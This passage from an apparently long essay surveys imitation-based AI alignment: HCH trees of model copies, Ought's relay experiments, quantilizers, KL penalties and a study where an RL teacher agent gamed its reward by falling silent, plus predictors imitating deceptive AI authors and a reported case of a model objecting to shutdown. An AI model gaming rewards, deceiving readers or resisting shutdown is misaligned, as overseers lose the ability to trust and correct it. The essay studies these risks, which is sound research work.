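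One of his readers suggested restarting the researcher instead. The simulated researcher wakes up on the same date every time, with no memory of earlier days but with written notes of all the work so far. The model then never has to predict the distant future. The model can also occasionally query the real researcher about what they would do next, to check that the imitation is still accurate.

Ten thousand years of this would take about 3.65 million restarts, roughly three times the number of people in the six-level tree. A message from the bottom of that tree reaches the top after six handovers. A mistake written in the notes on the first day could affect millions of later days, although it could also be corrected on any of them.

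Occasional checks would catch a steady drift but could easily miss rare failures. If the imitation goes badly wrong on one day in 100,000, there will be about 36 bad days in total. Checking one day in 1,000 at random would take 3,650 days of the real researcher's time and have only about a 4% chance of catching any of them. Checking the days on which the model's predictions are least certain would be better, if the model can estimate its uncertainty.

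The notes could also become too long to read in a day. A simulated researcher who needs all day to catch up will never add anything, and the real researcher would have the same trouble when asked to check the work.

### Experiments with people

Ought, a research non-profit, was set up partly to test whether people can solve problems in small, separate pieces. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an early experiment from 2018 in *Solving math problems by relay*. In it, 103 programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming problems that would probably have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes. Each person had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared notes document to someone new.

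They started 40 problems and solved four, spending 48 hours in total. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on one problem without finding a mistake in a single line of code, because ten minutes was too short to understand the whole program. One participant recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document and having time only to read it. Participants did better when the notes set out a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

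The participants had little practice, many of the problems got only a few turns, and the experiment had no proper comparison with people working alone. Even so, the relay fairly closely resembles the researcher with no memory, and it suggests that much of the work would go into writing notes that the next day's copy could use.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. The system accepted the main claim only if the judges approved every step.

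On 49 arguments averaging 4.2 steps, the system was right 69% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose the settings for combining judgments after seeing the results, and accuracy was between 55% and 67% under three other settings. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

Some of the mistakes came directly from the isolation. One false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was supported by quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as details scattered through the review made clear, such as a character who had finished college. No short quotation could show this, so judges who saw only the quotations had little chance of recognising that the claim was false.

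If the true claims failed because judges rejected sound steps independently, the judges must have rejected about 19% of the sound steps. A tree of depth 5 with the same branching would have about 150 steps, so at that rate it would almost never accept a true claim. Ought hoped that deeper trees would do better, but they would help only if the smaller steps were much easier to judge, which this experiment didn't test.

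### Teams of model copies

Since 2025, developers have built systems that look much more like HCH. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes one in which a model that reaches a subproblem starts a new copy of itself, with the same weights, and gives it only the subproblem. The copy can start further copies, and it returns only its answer.

Models can divide up work on their own. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports that models often recovered from a bad first attempt to break up a task, but that the first attempt still had an important effect on the final result. Showing a model examples of good breakdowns greatly improved its performance on a test with long texts, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

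Splitting up a problem can also waste compute. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several methods on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A single chain of thought was right 93.2% of the time and used about 400 tokens. Planning a list of subtasks and carrying them out was right 92.3% of the time and used about 2,440 tokens, six times as many. These problems are easy enough for one copy to solve, so there was little to gain. The copies that carried out the subtasks also saw the original question, which people at the bottom of an HCH tree usually wouldn't.

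Christiano and colleagues assumed only that a group of copies could do somewhat better than one, however inefficiently. Current systems support this for long texts and some research problems. They are much weaker evidence that the group would still behave like people, because the copies are no longer purely imitative. In *Recursive Language Models*, two small models learned to divide up tasks, one from a much larger model's successful attempts and the other through reinforcement learning. Copies in a team can also pick up bad habits from one another, as when cheating spread through Vaid's groups of agents. An HCH tree limits this by letting copies see only the questions and answers passed between them, but a copy can still pick up a bad idea from an answer it receives.

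## Does staying close to human behaviour guarantee safety?

Christiano's tree of imitated people is only worth building if a system that behaves like people is about as safe as they are. Cohen and Hutter defend a narrow version of that assumption, about human extinction. To cause extinction, they argue, a program would have to take control of humanity, which no person has ever done, and then let everyone die, which very few people in control would do. An imitator is trained to be indistinguishable from people, so the better the training works, the less likely such behaviour should be.

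They answer six objections. Most describe some part of the imitator taking control of its behaviour, but one, from the AI researcher David Krueger, doesn't require that.

### Is perfect planning simpler than human planning?

Krueger objects that the best possible way to do a task is often simpler to describe than the way a person would do it. For example, a program might learn from people with flights to catch, who leave home early, check the traffic and sometimes forget their passports. "Do whatever makes catching the flight most likely" is much shorter than a full account of these habits. A program that learned the shorter description might clear every other car off the road, or take control of anyone who could cause a delay.

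Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all its training data, and nobody in the data has behaved like that. Even very thorough people, such as chip makers or authors who agonise for hours over a paper, are easy to tell apart from someone who takes over the world to be sure. To fit the data, a description would have to combine ordinary human behaviour almost everywhere with perfect planning in a few special contexts, which makes it more complicated rather than simpler.

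This reply is convincing for situations that resemble the training data. In unfamiliar situations, the data may not distinguish "what a person would do" from another rule that has given the same results so far. A careful imitator would then give the other rule a small probability. If it only samples from its predictions, it will seldom act on that rule.

### Adding search or reward

Cohen and Hutter's argument holds only if the system imitates people well. This premise fails when developers add search or reward, because the system's actions then depend partly on a score. Best-of-n sampling can make a rare action much more common, and reinforcement learning can make it routine.

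Cohen and Hutter make the same distinction. They see much more risk in reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners than in imitators, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They advise regulators to treat the two kinds differently. Reasoning models don't fit neatly into either category, since they start as imitators and then learn from reward.

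Inference compute can also weaken the argument when no reward is involved. No person has taken control of humanity, but that record covers only people who lacked a million copies of themselves or 10,000 years to think. Even an exact imitation of a person with either advantage might do things that nobody has done before.

### Predictors and imitators

A reward can bring out only abilities that a model has or can learn. Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training on human text doesn't limit these abilities to human ones. The internet probably contains a list of numbers followed by their prime factors. Whoever wrote the line "8,051 = 83 × 97" could have chosen the two primes and multiplied them. A model that predicts the line from left to right is given 8,051 first and has to factorise it. For large primes this is far harder than multiplying them, so predicting a text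 can take more intelligence than producing it.

One critic replied that human brains also learn by predicting what their senses will report, and that perfectly predicting the light reaching an eye would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. In the critic's view, Yudkowsky's claim that the model's task is harder than being a human compares the task a model is trained on with the level of performance humans reach. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to rebut the claim that models can't become more intelligent than the text they learn from. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people are predictors at the same level of description as language models.

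Another reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is closer to Cohen and Hutter's argument. The commenter argued that text that manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, because none of the sources the model predicts would ever produce it. They allowed one exception, a model that expects its own output to appear in the training data. That exception has become more realistic, since the Olmo 3 training data already included machine-written text. Another reader objected that the reply assumes training has produced a model that actually tries to predict.

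A model's abilities may exceed those of the people it imitates even while its output stays human-like. For example, knowing the better moves may help a model predict a weak chess player's mistakes. Sampling from that model would still produce weak chess, but a reward for winning could bring out the better moves. Rewards could bring out dangerous abilities in the same way.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to get some of the benefit of scoring actions while limiting the damage from a bad score. Her quantilizer, which she presented at a 2016 workshop, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often people would choose them. With q = 0.1, its expected cost is at most 10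 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01, at most 100 times (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so the expected harm can rise by at most a factor of 1/q. This bound holds for any kind of harm, however poorly the score measures it.

Suppose people's plans for a project have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. One plan in 100,000 does hidden damage of 100,000 points, so the expected damage of a random human plan is 1 point. A quantilizer's average score is 100 − 50q, and its expected damage is at most 1/q. The table shows what the quantilizer can guarantee if the damaging plan has a high score.

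| Fraction sampled (q) | Average score | Greatest expected damage | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7 | 86 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

Sampling from roughly the top seventh of plans gives the best guarantee. Stricter selection than that barely raises the score but greatly increases the possible damage. A program that always chose the highest-scoring plan might choose the damaging one every time, for a result of −99,900.

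The best q depends on how much people's actions differ in value. If all the plans scored between 49 and 51, the average score would be 51 − q, and pure imitation would give the best guarantee because selecting among them could add almost nothing.

Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee if all we know about the hidden damage is that the base distribution keeps its average low. *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this the important part of the work, and notes that best-of-n is simpler and almost as good. *When to use quantilization* points out that a program that adds a human-likeness bonus to each action's score and picks the highest total has no such guarantee. It tends to settle on one fixed action, which might account for all the hidden damage.

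### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption behind it by arguing that designers may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. If people often do something very harmful that the designers didn't penalise, a quantilizer may do it more often than they do.

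In the essay, the best way to choose actions also depends on how large hidden damage and hidden benefits can be. If hidden damage has a known upper limit, choosing the highest-scoring action may be best. If both can be unlimited, any selection might discard the benefits and keep the damage, so only pure imitation has a guarantee. According to the essay, this second case is the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, because ordinary actions can have enormous effects far in the future. The essay leaves open whether quantilizers are useful for narrower tasks.

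The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions, because the factors multiply, as they do when software selects at every step of a response. Ten choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. To keep the original guarantee, the software has to quantilize whole sequences of actions, so it must generate and score complete plans in advance. An agent that makes thousands of decisions in response to events can't easily do this.

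A quantilizer might also hand its task to a program that simply maximises the score. MIRI's summary suggests that it would avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution. That was plausible in 2015, but people now routinely give tasks to AI agents, so delegating to an AI would be quite normal under an accurate model of current human behaviour.

In practice, the base distribution would also be a learned model with its own errors. If the model gives a 1-in-1,000 chance to a harmful action that people never take, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can take that action 10% of the time.

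### When the KL penalty uses a learned model

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning has a similar problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) examines what happens when developers penalise an agent for departing from a learned predictor of human behaviour instead of from human behaviour itself.

A predictor trained on 1,000 people who walked past a red button without pressing it might reasonably give a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the next person will press it. If nobody would ever press the button, KL(human, predictor) is only 0.001 nats, so the predictor is excellent by the usual training measure. An agent that always presses the button has a KL(agent, predictor) of ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, so a limit of 10 nats would allow it. Its KL(agent, human) is infinite, so a penalty based on the real people would have ruled out pressing the button.

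Caution about unfamiliar cases is good in a predictor, but an agent can exploit it. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and the weights then shift towards the programs that predict people well.

The proof adds a switch to any program that predicts people. The new program makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then outputs actions that earn the agent a nearly maximal reward. Both programs fit all data from before the event equally well. If the switch and the reward-seeking part take Δ extra bits, the new program keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore has a total penalty of at most about Δ × ln 2 nats.

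With Δ = 1,000, this is 693 nats. That is far more than 10, but it covers the agent's whole future after the event. If an agent is allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token, its total allowance reaches 693 nats after about 70,000 tokens, a length that long reasoning or agentic work can easily reach.

Collecting more human data hardly helps. It makes the predictor more accurate in familiar situations, but the agent needs only one simple event that hasn't happened before. The simplest new event does get more complex over time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

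The result also explains how Krueger's objection can fail against a pure imitator but still matter for an agent that seeks reward. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor still assigns some probability to simple behaviour that no person would choose. Sampling from the predictor rarely produces this behaviour, but an agent seeking reward can search for it.

Cohen and colleagues don't think a different measure of distance would solve the problem. Total variation distance is worse, even with a perfect model of people. If the limit is 1%, the agent can move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even if no person would ever take it.

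### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then trained a language model to see whether something similar happens in practice. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The software limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token conversation.

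With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student usually replied to an empty message with another empty message, which counted as neutral and earned the agent a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance to start the silence. After that, the predictor assigned high probability to more silence, so the penalty for continuing it was close to zero. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies and so more rewards. With 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

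A limit of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the predictor would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was further from people than from the model of people. This conclusion rests on judgement rather than measurement, and web text contains plenty of transcripts with missing lines. In the theorem, behaviour is simple because it earns a high reward, but that isn't why the silence was simple. The experiment still shows how an agent can use part of its limit to start a simple pattern and then use very little to continue it.

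Lengthening the conversation under the same total limit didn't make the agent more human-like. Silence was about as frequent under a 10-nat limit and more frequent under a 20-nat limit, even though the average penalty per token fell.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic predictor, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had designed earlier. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, rather than averaging over those models. Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that the person replies to a message and a 30% chance that they wait, while another gives 90% and 10%. The pessimistic predictor gives replying 70% and waiting 10%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks the person what to do.

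If one of the plausible models is exactly right, the pessimistic predictor never gives an action more probability than the real person does. The penalty for departing from the predictor is then at least as large as the penalty for departing from the person, and any action the person would never take stays forbidden. Developers can make the chance of ever discarding the right model as small as they like by keeping a wide enough range of models.

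The predictor needs a person available to answer its queries. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the probability of a query at each step is cubed, the sum of these cubes over all time is finite. The probability therefore can't stay at even 1% forever, but the theorem doesn't give a time by which queries become rare.

Nobody knows how to build such a predictor for language. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might approximate it, but models that learn from similar data may all miss the same possibility. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass humans.

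### Asking for work better than any person's

Users' requests can also cause a predictor to stop imitating people. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the whole process that puts text on the internet. A prompt is evidence about that process, and the model continues the prompt by inferring what kind of world and author probably produced it.

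They give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. Its players would almost certainly have been humans in 1990 and machines in 2022, so a good predictor asked to continue such a game would now imitate a chess program.

The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose AI systems write one paper in 1,000 on some subject, and that a famous problem is solved in one human paper in a million and one AI paper in a hundred. Given a paper that solves it, the probability of an AI author is

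(0.001 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001),

or about 91%. After the AI proofs of 2026, a model that knows about recent mathematics has good reason to make this kind of inference.

Hubinger and colleagues saw a small sign of it in GPT-3.5. They gave the model the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article, which it credited at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name right after the title, with no article in between, the model answered "Sophia". The article's machine-like style may have led the model to credit an AI, but this version had also been trained further as an assistant, which could have produced the same line.

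Long reasoning might make it easier for a model to infer that a machine wrote the text it is continuing, because the model reads its own output as it goes, and small differences from human text add up to strong evidence. The model may not be able to use all this evidence, but Hubinger and colleagues expect recognising machine text to be easier than writing text that passes for human. A model convinced that it is predicting itself would be especially unpredictable, because whatever it wrote would be a correct prediction.

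### From an AI author to a dangerous one

Imitating an AI isn't necessarily dangerous, and most AI text so far comes from fairly harmless assistants. Hubinger and colleagues worry about requests for work that only a very powerful AI could plausibly have done. If a model has to continue a document dated next year that gives a complete solution to the alignment problem, it may predict the text that a deceptive AI would write to manipulate its readers. This could happen even if the training data contains no text from such an AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to one existing.

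Another of the six objections Cohen and Hutter answer involves a scenario from the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to believe it is a character in a story about an AI takeover and acts the part. They reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that would really take over the world, so neither could an imitation of that author. This protection disappears if the model is imitating an AI author, because the only limit is then how well the model can guess what such an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues think even a mediocre guess could be dangerous, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a person doing their best to act like a hostile superintelligence.

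Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking the model for work by people in a world without advanced AI. Developers could label all the training text with its date and web address, then request text with labels that suggest a human author. But a brilliant result with an early date is improbable, so the model may assign a high probability to the label being false. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the method to work only up to a slightly superhuman level.

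Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem. At its theoretical optimum, training with a KL penalty reweights the original model's texts according to their reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this is like updating a belief by Bayes' rule, with the reward as the evidence. So training a model to produce superhuman work is much like stating in its prompt that the work is superhuman, and may likewise favour text that the model associates with an AI author.

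### Human-like behaviour can also do harm

Even a perfect imitation of people would be safe only in a limited sense. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about extinction, and people often do less serious harm. If one person in 10,000 would steal when given the chance, a perfect imitator with a million chances would steal about 100 times. A human-like system might also object to being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more often when it reasoned for longer.

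*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is more hopeful. It argues that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably are too, and that if people aren't, the outlook is bad whatever developers build. But the systems would need the kinder human motives in particular, and the essay describes producing these as an unsolved problem. The essay is about future AI modelled on the brain, not language models.

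AI systems may not need especially human-like motives to be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AI systems with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods produce a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would create a world of no value to people.

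Carlsmith accepts that almost any flaw in an AI's goals could be disastrous if the AI pursued them without limit. This includes flaws in human-like goals, so being human-like is not enough to make an AI with that much power safe. Even perfect goals would give an AI a reason to take control, if only to improve the world. But he thinks developers should aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and rejects any option that involves deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power.

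Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers that recognise cats. They make some mistakes that no person would make, so they must work differently from human vision, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. In the same way, an AI might have a concept he calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This is dangerous only if the AI meets those cases and does something catastrophic in them.

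Extra search makes options that are schmonest but not honest easier to find. If one option in 10,000 is like this, an AI that considers a single option will almost never find one, but an AI that considers 10,000 will find at least one 63% of the time. If dishonesty helps with the AI's task, that option may well have the highest score. Similarly, if somebody used a cat classifier to pick the most cat-like of a million random images, the top-scoring image might not show a cat.

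Carlsmith notes that an AI that pursues a goal persistently may find a harmful route that its rules don't quite forbid, and that the same could happen to an AI that shares human ideals of virtue. If an AI's motives are strange, people will also find it harder to predict how those motives will apply in a new situation. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he singles out philosophy as an area where resemblance to people does matter.

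He thinks relying on strange motives might work, especially for systems that aren't yet powerful enough to take over easily. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives to stop AI systems smarter than people from seeking power, and wants any such reliance to be brief.
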